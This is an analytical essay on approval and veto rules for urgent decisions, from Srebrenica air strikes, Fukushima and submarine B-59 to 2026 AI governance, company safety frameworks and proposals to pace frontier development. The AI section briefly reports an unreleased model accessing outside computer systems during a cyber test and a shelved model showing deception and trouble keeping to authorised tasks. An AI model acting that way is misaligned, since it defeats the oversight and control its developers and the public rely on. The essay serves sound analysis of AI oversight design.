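*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 systematic review, distinguishes an independent check from a "primed" one, in which the second nurse already knows the answer the first expects. Both leave the same two signatures on the chart. The review lists interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded wards and the lack of a second nurse among the main reasons nurses skip the check or do it badly. All of these are more likely in an emergency, so a second signature may take longest to get, and be the least reliable evidence of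 a careful check, when a ward is under the most pressure.

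## Case histories from war, nuclear risk and public warnings

Researchers can average over hundreds of heart attack patients treated under the same hospital rule, but they can't rerun a siege or a reactor accident to see what would have happened under a different one. However, official inquiries and archives sometimes record to the minute who asked for approval, who answered and what they said.

### Two keys for air strikes in Bosnia

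During the Bosnian war of 1992–95, the UN Security Council declared Srebrenica and five other places "safe areas" and told its peacekeeping force, UNPROFOR, to deter attacks on them. The peacekeepers were few and lightly armed, so they depended on NATO's aircraft. In August 1993 the two organisations agreed on a *dual key*, under which NATO would launch air strikes only if UNPROFOR's Force Commander and NATO's commander for southern Europe both consented. The UN Secretary-General also had to authorise the first use of air power. According to Hansard (1994), the record of the British Parliament, he let his Special Representative in the region approve *close air support*, meaning attacks on forces threatening peacekeepers, from February 1994.

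The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General pursuant to General Assembly resolution 53/35* (1999) traces the dual-key arrangement from its first test. On 12 March 1994, French peacekeepers at Bihac asked for air support against a Serb tank, but none came because the approvals took too long. Four weeks later, Serb forces shelled Gorazde. UNPROFOR asked for support in the afternoon, and NATO aircraft bombed a Serb command post at 18:26 the same day. Either the UN or NATO could effectively veto an attack. After a Serb missile brought down a NATO aircraft on 16 April, NATO's commander said he would approve no more attacks on minor battlefield targets.

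When Bosnian Serb forces attacked Srebrenica in July 1995, the Dutch battalion there needed five sign-offs to get NATO air support, although the process had only two veto players. Its request had to pass through a regional headquarters in Tuzla, UNPROFOR's headquarters in Sarajevo, and the Force Commander and Special Representative in Zagreb before NATO could act.

| Request for close air support | How far it got | Result |
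|---|---|---|
| 6 July, early afternoon | Sarajevo | staff discouraged it because they did not think the criteria for a last resort had been met |
| 8 July, early afternoon | Sarajevo | staff preferred to withdraw the peacekeepers under fire |
| 10 July, evening | Zagreb | Force Commander postponed it until morning because of darkness and the risk of hitting friendly troops |
| 11 July, 07:45 | Zagreb, where the Special Representative approved it at 12:17 | aircraft dropped two bombs at about 14:40, after Serb troops had entered the town |

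NATO refused none of these requests. Officers in Sarajevo turned down the first two before they reached the Force Commander or the Special Representative. On 9 July an aide therefore told the Special Representative, correctly, that no request had arrived in Zagreb. A researcher who counted two veto players and checked when each had refused would miss both refusals in Sarajevo.

The last request for air support was made almost seven hours before a bomb fell. The request took about two and a quarter hours to reach Sarajevo, perhaps because a staff officer thought it was incomplete or on the wrong form, or because the fax lines were down. Sarajevo then spent 45 minutes having the target list extended. Zagreb received the request at about 11:00 and took more than an hour to approve it. By then the aircraft, which had been in the air since 06:00, had gone back to Italy to refuel. Meanwhile, the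 Dutch soldiers were in their bunkers because they believed that large air strikes would begin automatically at about 07:00.

These hours may have mattered less than they seem, because the Serb attack had paused overnight and did not resume until about 11:00. Earlier refusals probably did more harm. According to Serb documents and officials, the attackers at first had limited aims and decided to take the whole enclave only after they met little resistance. Bombing on 6 or 8 July might have changed that decision. After the town fell, Serb forces killed thousands of men and boys.

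Participants at a 2015 conference agreed that the dual key had hampered an effective response (US Holocaust Memorial Museum, 2015). David Harland, a former UN official in Bosnia, told a court that the failure to use air power had contributed very largely to the fall of Srebrenica, and he blamed the UN's command structure (RFE/RL). But records of telephone calls between the leaders of key governments were still classified twenty years later, so it is hard to tell how much those leaders influenced the officers who refused.

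The UN's key also protected people. Serb forces had taken peacekeepers hostage in May 1995, and after the two bombs fell on 11 July they threatened to kill their Dutch captives and shell the refugees. The Dutch defence minister asked the UN to stop the air attack, and it did. Countries with soldiers on the ground had good reason to want a say over bombing by countries without any, as Buchanan and Tullock's idea of external costs would suggest. The residents of Srebrenica had no say in the decision, though they were the ones harmed by inaction.

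### After the UN moved its key

The arrangement changed within weeks. Ministers from 15 countries met in London on 21 July and threatened a decisive response to any attack on Gorazde. NATO then authorised wider air strikes, and the Secretary-General delegated the UN's key to the Force Commander, General Bernard Janvier. The Los Angeles Times (1995) described an American plan that would have bypassed Janvier as well and given the decision to General Rupert Smith, the UNPROFOR commander in Sarajevo.

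Chance produced much the same result. Shortly after 11:00 on 28 August, a mortar round killed 37 people in and around a Sarajevo market. Janvier was away, so Smith had the authority to approve air strikes for the UN. He did so at about 20:00 without consulting his superiors or the countries that had supplied his troops, and officials in New York found out six hours later. NATO began bombing at 03:00 on 30 August. Four days later, civilian vehicles could drive into Sarajevo unhindered for the first time since May 1992.

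This response was slower than the one on 11 July, since 40 hours passed between the mortar attack and the first bombs. But Smith used part of that time to get a group of peacekeepers out of Serb-held territory, where they could have become hostages, and the attack that followed was a sustained campaign instead of two bombs. Judging the two responses by elapsed time alone would miss that this one was better.

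By August the UN had cut the number of sign-offs behind its own key, but both keys still existed, so the number of veto players had not changed. Governments were also more willing to use force after Srebrenica, UNPROFOR had fewer exposed troops and a new force with heavy guns, and a Croatian offensive had weakened the Serbs. The shorter chain probably still mattered, because UN officials in New York had reservations about the operation even after it began. If Smith had asked them first, they might have delayed or limited it. But they might also have agreed, since the Secretary-General had already overridden his Special Representative's doubts about automatic air strikes.

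### NATO's silence procedure and the Kosovo targets

NATO decides by consensus, so its own key required the consent of 16 governments in 1995 and 19 by 1999. To avoid waiting for a reply from each of them, it often uses a *silence procedure*, in which the Secretary General circulates a draft with a deadline. Any member can still veto the draft by objecting before the deadline, which diplomats call breaking silence, but otherwise it is adopted.

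In the earlier model of reply times, if each government took 2 hours to reply on average, collecting 19 approvals in parallel would take about 7 hours on average, and much longer if one government was slow. With a silence procedure and a six-hour deadline, the answer comes after six hours even if nobody replies. But with these reply times, a government that wants to object has a 5% chance of missing the deadline, or 14% if the deadline is four hours.

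The silence procedure does not help when a member is determined to refuse. In February 2003, before the invasion of Iraq, Belgium and France broke silence, with German support, on a plan to prepare for the defence of Turkey. NATO approved the plan six days later, after Belgium and Germany had given way. It got around France's veto by taking the decision in its Defence Planning Committee, to which France did not belong.

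During the air campaign over Kosovo, from 24 March to 10 June 1999, NATO's 19 governments agreed on broad categories of targets rather than voting on each one. But the United States, Britain and France reviewed sensitive targets one by one, and any country could keep its own aircraft or bases out of an attack. France objected to some targets in Belgrade, including bridges. Lieutenant General Michael Short, who commanded the air operation, later told US senators that he would have struck Belgrade hard from the first night.

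Nobody can know whether that would have ended the war sooner. Short had reason to blame the politicians, and a government with no say over targets might have left the campaign. The reviews also failed to prevent one of the campaign's most serious mistakes. On 7 May, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. According to the US government, whose account China did not accept, the Central Intelligence Agency had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but got its location wrong. The databases that reviewers used to check for protected buildings still listed the embassy at an old address, so more reviewers using the same databases would not have helped.

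### Seawater at Fukushima

Under a silence procedure, everyone knows what it means when an approver does not answer, but managers at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant had to guess in March 2011. The tsunami of 11 March had knocked out the plant's power, and by the next afternoon workers were running out of fresh water to cool the Unit 1 reactor. Seawater was available, but it can make a reactor permanently unusable, and critics later accused the plant's owner, TEPCO, of hesitating for that reason. In *The Decision to Inject Seawater*, TEPCO replies that cooling was urgent and that it had no other choice once the fresh water was gone.

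The company gives the sequence for 12 March in TEPCO's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Unit Seawater Injection Timeline and Discontinuance*.

| Time (approximate) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | plant superintendent orders preparations for seawater, and TEPCO's president approves |
| 14:54 | superintendent orders the injection |
| 15:36 | explosion damages the hoses just before they are ready |
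| 18:05 | staff learn that the industry minister has ordered the injection under his legal powers |
| 19:04 | seawater injection begins |
| 19:25 | TEPCO's liaison at the prime minister's office reports that the office has not yet approved it |

The explosion caused most of the delay of more than four hours between the superintendent's order and the start of seawater injection. Approval became a problem only after pumping had started. When the liaison's message arrived, headquarters and the plant agreed to suspend pumping, although a minister had already ordered the injection. Headquarters assumed that the prime minister, who led the government's emergency response, was still taking advice and that TEPCO could not go ahead without him. The liaison expected only a short pause.

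Nobody at the prime minister's office had refused, as far as TEPCO's account shows. Managers treated a missing answer as a veto, perhaps because Japan's emergency rules did not clearly separate the government's responsibilities from the operator's. The superintendent, Masao Yoshida, kept pumping because he thought stopping would be more dangerous, so the decision to suspend had no effect.

TEPCO later estimated that most of the fuel in Unit 1 had melted before that afternoon. A pause in the evening would therefore not have caused the meltdown, though it could have made the consequences worse. The company had an interest in showing that it had acted promptly and that any hesitation came from deference to the government, so its timeline is more reliable on the order of events than on motives.

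Yoshida's decision was also the kind of unilateral action Bostrom and colleagues warn about, since he went ahead while others with authority still had doubts. He knew more about the state of the plant than anyone in Tokyo. He could have done the same thing without disobedience if a rule had let the person on site continue an urgent measure unless someone with authority actually said no.

### Submarine B-59

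The best-known story of a veto preventing disaster comes from the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962, American ships and aircraft were trying to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In the popular version, which History Hit's *Vasili Arkhipov* repeats, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, wanted to fire the torpedo but needed the consent of both the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and the submarine brigade's chief of staff, Vasily Arkhipov, who refused. In 2002 the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* quoted an archive director who said that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world".

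The witnesses disagree about this version. Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio intercept team, gave his account to the journalist Alexander Mozgovoi for *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002). In that account, Savitsky shouted that they would blast the Americans, then controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and Maslennikov, and decided to surface. This places the crisis under water, but other testimony published by the National Security Archive (2022), a research institute in Washington, places it on the conning tower after the submarine had surfaced.

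| Account | Where the crisis happened | What prevented an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Orlov, on board | under water | Savitsky calmed down and consulted two officers |
| Ryurik Ketov, captain of another submarine | on the conning tower | a man with signalling equipment blocked the stairs, and Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back |
| Arkhipov, speaking in 1997 | on the conning tower | after a couple of minutes it became clear that an aircraft was firing past the submarine, not at it |
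| History Hit | under water | Arkhipov refused a consent that the rules required |

Arkhipov was the only one of these witnesses on the conning tower, and he said the least. He never described his own part and mentioned an attack only as something a captain might have ordered after an emergency dive. He considered the press reports an attempt to discredit the Soviet navy, so he may have left things out deliberately. Orlov and Ketov were more explicit, but neither saw what happened on the tower. The archive's account mentions no rule that three officers had to agree, and it reports that Savitsky's order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

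If the popular version is right, a unanimity rule stopped a nuclear attack, and B-59 is evidence for required approvals. If Ketov is right, Arkhipov helped because he was still on the tower and could see what the Americans were doing. A second observer like him could be valuable even without a veto. On Ketov's account, the blocked stairway, which nobody had designed as a safeguard, also gave Arkhipov time to speak.

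The evidence also doesn't show how close Savitsky came to firing. His order to prepare the torpedo might have led to a launch, or he might have changed his mind before the crew was ready. Either way, the episode lasted minutes, and talking to a colleague beside him took almost no time. Having to get permission from Moscow would have taken much longer.

### Hawaii's false missile alert

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, during a drill, one officer at Hawaii's emergency management agency sent a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile to phones and broadcasters across the state. Nobody else had to approve it. The Benton Institute's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* gives 8:20 as the time of the agency's first public correction, on social media. A correction through the alert system itself took 38 minutes.

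The agency first said that an employee had sent a live alert instead of a test by mistake, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Alerting* (2018). Investigators from the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) later learned that the officer had reported believing the attack was real. When MPR News (2018) covered their early findings, they had not been able to interview the officer and could not judge whether this was true, but they noted that the officer had correctly remembered hearing "This is not a drill" in the recorded message. The final report in April accepted the officer's account. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error* quotes the report's conclusion that the main human error was a failure to hear or understand that the message was part of an exercise.

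Afterwards, Hawaii required two officers to approve every test and every live alert. If the false alarm came from choosing the wrong option on a screen, a second officer would almost certainly have caught it. A sincere belief that the threat was real would have been harder to catch, because a colleague who heard the same recording might have made the same mistake. But the other officers on duty had understood that it was a drill, so the new rule would probably have worked.

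The delay from a second approval depends on where the second officer is. Suppose residents would have 15 minutes to find shelter from a real missile. A colleague in the same room who takes 30 seconds to confirm the alert uses up about 3% of that time. If the agency needs 10 minutes to find someone, it loses two thirds of the time. The rule therefore works only if two qualified officers are always on duty.

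Requiring a second sign-off does not fix the other failure, the slow correction. Officials realised within minutes that the alert was false, and the US Pacific Command, which would have detected a real missile, quickly confirmed this, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. The agency had no procedure for withdrawing a false alert, and nobody is known to have vetoed a correction. The two-person rule could make future corrections slower if it also applies to cancellations. But letting one person cancel alerts would also be risky, since a mistaken cancellation during a real attack could send people out of their shelters. Preparing a cancellation message in advance, which two officers in the room can approve together, would save more time than dropping the second approval.

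### Vetoes and the decision to go to war

In principle, vetoes should help keep countries out of wars, because peace is usually the default and a leader who needs others' consent to fight may not get it. Single cases cannot show whether this generally happens, and statistical studies give the idea only partial support. *Domestic Structure, Decisional Constraints, and War* (Morgan and Campbell, 1991) found that among major powers, but not minor ones, disputes between states were less likely to turn into war when leaders faced stronger constraints at home.

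*Explaining Wars Fought by Established Democracies* (Leblang and Chan, 2003) compared established democracies with each other. Of the institutions it examined, proportional representation was the most consistently linked with fewer wars. This system tends to produce coalition governments, so the result may reflect the vetoes of coalition parties. It may also reflect other differences, since many countries that use proportional representation are small and have little capacity to fight abroad.

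Both outcomes differ somewhat from starting a conflict. A country can be at war because it was attacked, and an enemy may be more willing to attack a government it expects to respond slowly. Constraints could then reduce the number of wars a country starts without reducing the number it fights. Once fighting begins, vetoes can also prolong it, as in the civil wars Cunningham studied.

### Which cases reach the history books

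Srebrenica, B-59 and Hawaii are famous because of what happened or nearly happened there, so they are a poor sample for estimating how often approvals help or harm. Suppose an approver delays ten warranted actions with terrible results and stops 30 rash ones. If every disaster leads to an inquiry but only one in ten prevented mistakes becomes public, historians will know of ten harmful delays and three useful refusals, even though the useful refusals outnumbered the harmful delays three to one.

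B-59 shows how such evidence disappears. The Americans did not know what had happened, and the Soviet commanders left it out of their December 1962 draft report to their superiors. They tried to suppress the story for almost 40 years. Nobody knows how many similar episodes remain secret. But near-misses can also be exaggerated when people retell them, and a story about one man's refusal is easier to remember than one about a blocked stairway. The record may therefore contain too few cases of restraint and overstate the role of a veto in those it includes.

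Quick approvals attract even less attention. The dual key is notorious for the delays at Srebrenica, but few people remember that NATO bombed near Gorazde on the same day UNPROFOR asked. A fair assessment would need a list of every request for air support and every occasion when commanders didn't ask because they expected a refusal. The UN inquiry comes close to such a list for six days in July 1995, but it could not establish whether officers had rejected three requests or five.

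A slow procedure can also give reluctant officials an excuse, because they don't have to refuse openly if a form is incomplete or a target list needs updating. Kofi Annan, who led the UN's peacekeeping department during the war and was Secretary-General when the UN published its report, wrote that he and other senior officials had been deeply reluctant to bomb. They feared reprisals, losing control of events, disrupting aid and being drawn into the war. The inquiry found no evidence of a secret deal to give up air strikes in return for hostages, but officials with these fears could be reluctant without one.

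One way to separate the two causes is to compare the same procedure when the people in charge wanted to act and when they did not. At Gorazde in April 1994, dual-key approval took hours. At Srebrenica, the first request got no further than Sarajevo, and five days passed before any bombs fell. The rule was much the same, so it cannot explain the whole difference. At Bihac, by contrast, the UN blamed the approval process itself, which nobody had used before. Practice might have removed much of that delay, but it would have done little to persuade officers who thought bombing should be a last resort.

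## How many parties should agree on urgent AI decisions

In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. An unreleased model had accessed outside computer systems during an internal cyber test, and OpenAI wanted to strengthen its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI could pause its own run alone, but it could not have made its competitors pause too. Releasing a model also follows a different procedure from stopping one.

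| Decision | Who must agree | Default without agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a training run or withdraw a model | the company's leaders | the run or the model continues |
| Train or release a model | the company's leaders, advised by an internal group | training usually continues, release waits |
| Warn outsiders of a danger | the company's leaders, unless the law requires a report | no warning, or a report by a legal deadline |
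| Impose a measure on all US developers | the House, the Senate and the President | no measure |

In the EU, a regulator can also force a stop. Since August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine the company if it refuses. No US law requires federal approval before a company trains or releases a model.

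### Approval inside the companies

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviews one report on what a new model can do and another on its safeguards, then judges the remaining risk and advises on release, as OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains. Under the company's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, its leadership can approve or reject this advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. The people who have studied the danger most closely therefore have no formal veto. By default, a model dangerous enough to reach the framework's "High" threshold may not go into use until its safeguards are sufficient, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development.

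OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026. It also dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the team's work to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Dissolving the team did not remove a sign-off, but it may affect the quality of the evidence that reaches the people who sign.

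Google DeepMind works under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, developers must write a *safety case*, an argument that they have reduced severe risks to an acceptable level, and a corporate governance body must approve it before the model becomes generally available. If that body does not answer, the model stays unreleased. But the requirement applies to general availability, and a company can use a powerful model internally for months before that. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, calls the new governance section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement.

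Anthropic's rules of May 2025 required the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" to decide together, and to tell the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes its current governance commitments as similar. The company now also publishes reports on whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. According to Anthropic, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of these reports since April, and it must approve the reviewers. The Trust can therefore influence who examines the evidence, but this power does not let it veto the model.

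Each of these procedures has several steps, but almost all the vetoes belong to people who work for the same company and have an interest in its success. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and OpenAI is preparing to do the same. A second signature may be a formality when both signatories want the same thing, as with the French President's signature on ordinances.

### What the White House accord adds

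On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) summarises it as a four-point plan centred on internal controls and independent audits. The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed to the following (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

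| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The accord adds people who review the evidence but no veto players. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described its terms as an instruction to companies to press ahead and police themselves. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. An audit can therefore delay a model indefinitely if the company makes release conditional on it, and otherwise the model may be in use long before the auditor reports.

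The federal government also reviews some frontier models (the most capable ones) under an executive order of 2 June 2026. The review is voluntary, and as of September the government had not published its framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the President to publish it. Without the text, outsiders could not tell whether a federal reviewer with concerns could delay a release or only comment on it.

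### Duties to report

Some warnings now have a legal deadline instead of needing approval. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to report serious incidents to the state. The EU's AI Act imposes a similar duty, and a voluntary code of practice that most large developers have signed sets time limits for reporting.

| Rule | Time limit for a first report |
|---|---|
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
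| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

An executive cannot lawfully veto such a report. But 15 days is a long time if a model is still running uncontrolled on other people's computers, and the officials who receive the reports need not tell the public. The rules also mainly cover harm that has already happened or control that a company has already lost, so a company that discovers a danger while testing a model may have no duty to tell anyone.

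### Two decisions in the autumn of 2026

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The Wall Street Journal described more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI's published rules imply that the Safety Advisory Group gave advice and that leadership decided, but the company has not described their discussion. We therefore know that the procedure can produce a refusal, but not whether one person's objection was enough. The refusal also kept to the default, which was not to release the model. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the refusal probably delayed the company by a matter of weeks.

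The other decision was about a warning, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, which the two companies published on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or reveal their methods. They told the US government before the public, but nothing published so far shows that officials had to approve the statement.

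A few days earlier, Anthropic had handled a less dangerous discovery differently. On 30 November it disclosed that its models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind newer encryption standards (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, so attackers could do little with the news. The weaknesses announced on 5 December affect algorithms now in use, and describing them fully would have helped attackers as well as defenders.

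The companies split the warning into parts. Officials heard first, the public then learned that a problem existed, and the details stayed secret. A limited warning to people who can fix the problem carries less risk than a public one, so it needs fewer approvals and can go out sooner. On 2 December the National Security Agency had already urged the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to newer standards, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* in The Record (2026). Acting together also reduced the risk of the unilateralist's curse.

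### Amodei's proposals

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to move some of these decisions out of the companies. He called for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI, and measures to pace the frontier.

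Two of the proposals would change who must agree. The first would let the government block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for this so that officials cannot act arbitrarily or in secret. Under the second, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. An agency could extend the wait, which is meant to prevent a chain of models that each build the next without human understanding.

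The waiting period requires no sign-off. It ends automatically after sixty or ninety days, which gives auditors and embedded evaluators time to find problems but no power to refuse. The blocking power is a veto, and it would apply to internal use, which most of the companies' own release rules cover less fully. Evaluators with employee-like access would have no veto, but a second observer can help without one, as Arkhipov may have shown on the conning tower of the submarine B-59.

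Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days for every model improvement, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. It would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, because several generations of models would each have to wait. These are medians from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty. Lifland supports the wait but considers it too short, and would prefer a pause in AI research followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown.

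Anthropic has voluntarily tried some of this. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a frontier-advancing model in research on better models. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's research continued. The 14-day wait would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic keeps to it through a period of rapid progress. Amodei was considering the company's competitive position and Lifland the arrival of dangerous capabilities, but the comparison suggests that a pause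 achieves little if it halts one activity while others continue.

### Sacks's objection

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that a large laboratory with a single family of models can absorb the fixed costs of assessments and audits, but that these costs do not suit the many small custom models businesses are building. If an audit costs the same for every model, a company with 200 models pays 200 times as much as a company with one.

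This is a serious objection to requiring approval for all models, but a weaker one if only a handful need it. Amodei addresses his proposals to frontier developers, and Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens. But safety advocates worry about smaller models that anyone can download and alter, and the more of these a law exempts, the less it protects against that danger. Large companies could also gain an advantage by helping to write the tests that later entrants must pass.

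Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that in September Sacks told the two companies to slow down by themselves if they wanted to. He opposed an approval regime, and he also opposed suspending antitrust law because he thought it would let them form a cartel. He argued that product liability should keep them in check instead. The EU will apply strict liability to software from 9 December 2026.

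Liability causes no delay because it requires no approvals. It makes a company pay for wrongful action and leaves the decision to the people who know the product. It works best where courts can trace the harm and the company can afford to pay, and neither is likely after a catastrophe. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, because he thinks the incentives from liability alone are inadequate.

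Sacks's suggestion that the companies agree to slow down could also end in a war of attrition, with each waiting for the others to pause first. A 60-day wait that applies to every developer avoids this because it leaves their relative positions roughly unchanged, but it is hard to enact. In the United States, such a law needs the agreement of three veto players (the House, the Senate and the President), unless two thirds of each chamber override a presidential veto. VandeHei and Allen noted that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were no new laws. Congress could reduce the delay in later emergencies if the three veto players agreed once to create an agency that could then block a dangerous run by itself.

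No US agency could stop a foreign developer. Any country able to train frontier models has an effective veto over a worldwide pause, because it can keep training them without anyone's consent. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would require slowing progress for many years, far longer than the US lead over China, so international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei places less weight on such an agreement, although he welcomed a new hotline between the US and Chinese governments for reporting incidents.

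### Few to stop, many to start

An obvious design for all these decisions is to let one or two people stop an action but require many to agree before it starts. The argument for it is that a company can resume a paused training run from a saved copy, but nobody can recall a model once its *weights*, the numbers that make it work, are on thousands of computers.

A small example shows how much depends on this. Suppose a finished model has a 2% chance of a dangerous flaw. Releasing it brings a benefit of 50 if it is safe and a loss of 1,000 if it is flawed. Releasing it today is worth

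0.98 × 50 − 0.02 × 1,000 = 29.

Two more weeks of testing would find a flaw 80% of the time, but would reduce the benefit of a safe model from 50 to 45. Waiting is worth

0.98 × 45 − 0.02 × 0.20 × 1,000 = 40.1.

A reviewer should therefore hold the model back even though releasing it immediately would do more good than harm on average. Now suppose the company runs the model on its own computers and can withdraw it quickly, so a flaw causes a loss of only 100. Releasing today is then worth 47 and waiting is worth 43.7. With these figures, testing is worthwhile only if a flaw would cause a loss of more than about 306.

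The argument supports extra approvals for steps that are hard to reverse, whether they start or stop something. A company that restarts a paused run can pause it again an hour later, but it may be unable to undo publishing a model's weights or letting the model design its successor. Withdrawing a model may also cause irreparable harm, for example to a hospital that relies on it.

The number of people who can stop a project should also be limited. If any one of ten people can halt it, all ten must in effect agree for it to continue, and we have seen that adding reviewers beyond the best number increases losses. According to VandeHei and Allen, some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models entirely, so if every employee could halt training, someone probably would have done so already.

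#### False stops

The harm from a mistaken stop depends mainly on how the company resumes work. If five people can each halt a training run, and each has a 1% chance per month of halting a safe one by mistake, there will be about 0.6 mistaken stops a year on average.

| People who can stop | Days lost per year if a false stop lasts 3 days | Days lost per year if it lasts 6 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 5 |
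| 5 | 1.8 | 25 |

If five people can each stop work and there is a quick way to restart, less time is wasted than if only one person can stop it but restarting is slow. Letting anyone stop work but requiring everyone to agree before it restarts is therefore a bad combination. Long false stops would also make people hesitate to stop work when the danger is real, since they would have to answer for weeks of lost work if they were wrong.

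#### Stops in a race

Anthropic argues that a pause can do lasting harm if competitors continue. In its current policy, it warns that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not yet happened but seems likely enough to prepare for.

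In the earlier example, waiting was worth 11.1 more than releasing at once. If losing the lead to a careless competitor would cause a loss of 200, waiting is still better as long as the chance of losing the lead by waiting is below about 5.5%. The chance may well be that small for a two-week test by a company with a lead of several months, but it would not be for a year-long pause.

The argument deserves some suspicion because it is convenient for the company making it. Each developer can regard itself as the careful one, and then all of them continue. The argument also has little force against a rule that binds everyone, which is one reason the companies ask for legislation. But if only one country imposes a stop, the same argument applies between governments.

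#### Abuse of a stop power

A single person or agency that can stop a project can also demand something in return for letting it proceed, like the veto holder in the bargaining experiment by Kagel and colleagues. A government could threaten to block a model unless the company supported its policies, or could delay one company to help another. Amodei's defined process would make this harder to hide. Lifland accepts that government decisions will be contested and have many problems, because the science of risk assessment is still weak, but prefers this to letting companies weigh the risks of their own products.

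Giving the power to industry raises a similar problem. Karpf (2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*) objects that Amodei wants to help set the speed of a race his company is currently winning, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. A leading company can sincerely believe in a slowdown and still benefit from one that preserves its lead.

The opposite failure may be more common inside companies. A safety officer with the power to stop a release may go years without using it if colleagues' pay depends on releasing. The officers in Sarajevo who turned down air support had no such financial interest and still found reasons to wait. An approver outside the company would be more independent but know less and take longer to reach.

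### Making the rule work quickly

Appointing deputies is the simplest remedy for delay. Training runs continue through nights and weekends, so if alarms came at random times, about three quarters would fall outside a 40-hour working week. If the person who can stop a run is unreachable 30% of the time, and a deputy is independently unreachable just as often, both are unreachable only 9% of the time. The evidence from other fields is fairly good. Removing the approval in Perth helped mainly after hours, and General Smith was deputising when he approved the Sarajevo air strikes. Nobody has measured the effect of deputies in an AI company, but an absent approver would cause delay there for the same reason as in other fields.

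Deadlines matter because they settle what happens when nobody answers. Under NATO's silence procedure, a missing reply counts as consent, while managers at Fukushima treated one as a refusal. An AI company could decide in advance that a run pauses if nobody answers a serious alarm within an hour, and that an irreversible release never goes ahead without explicit approval. This proposal rests on reasoning and precedent. NATO's experience shows that governments can work with a rule about silence, but not that it leads to better decisions. It is too early to know whether the reporting laws' deadlines of 24 hours or 15 days change what companies do, and the estimates for a 60 to 90 day wait come from a model of AI progress.

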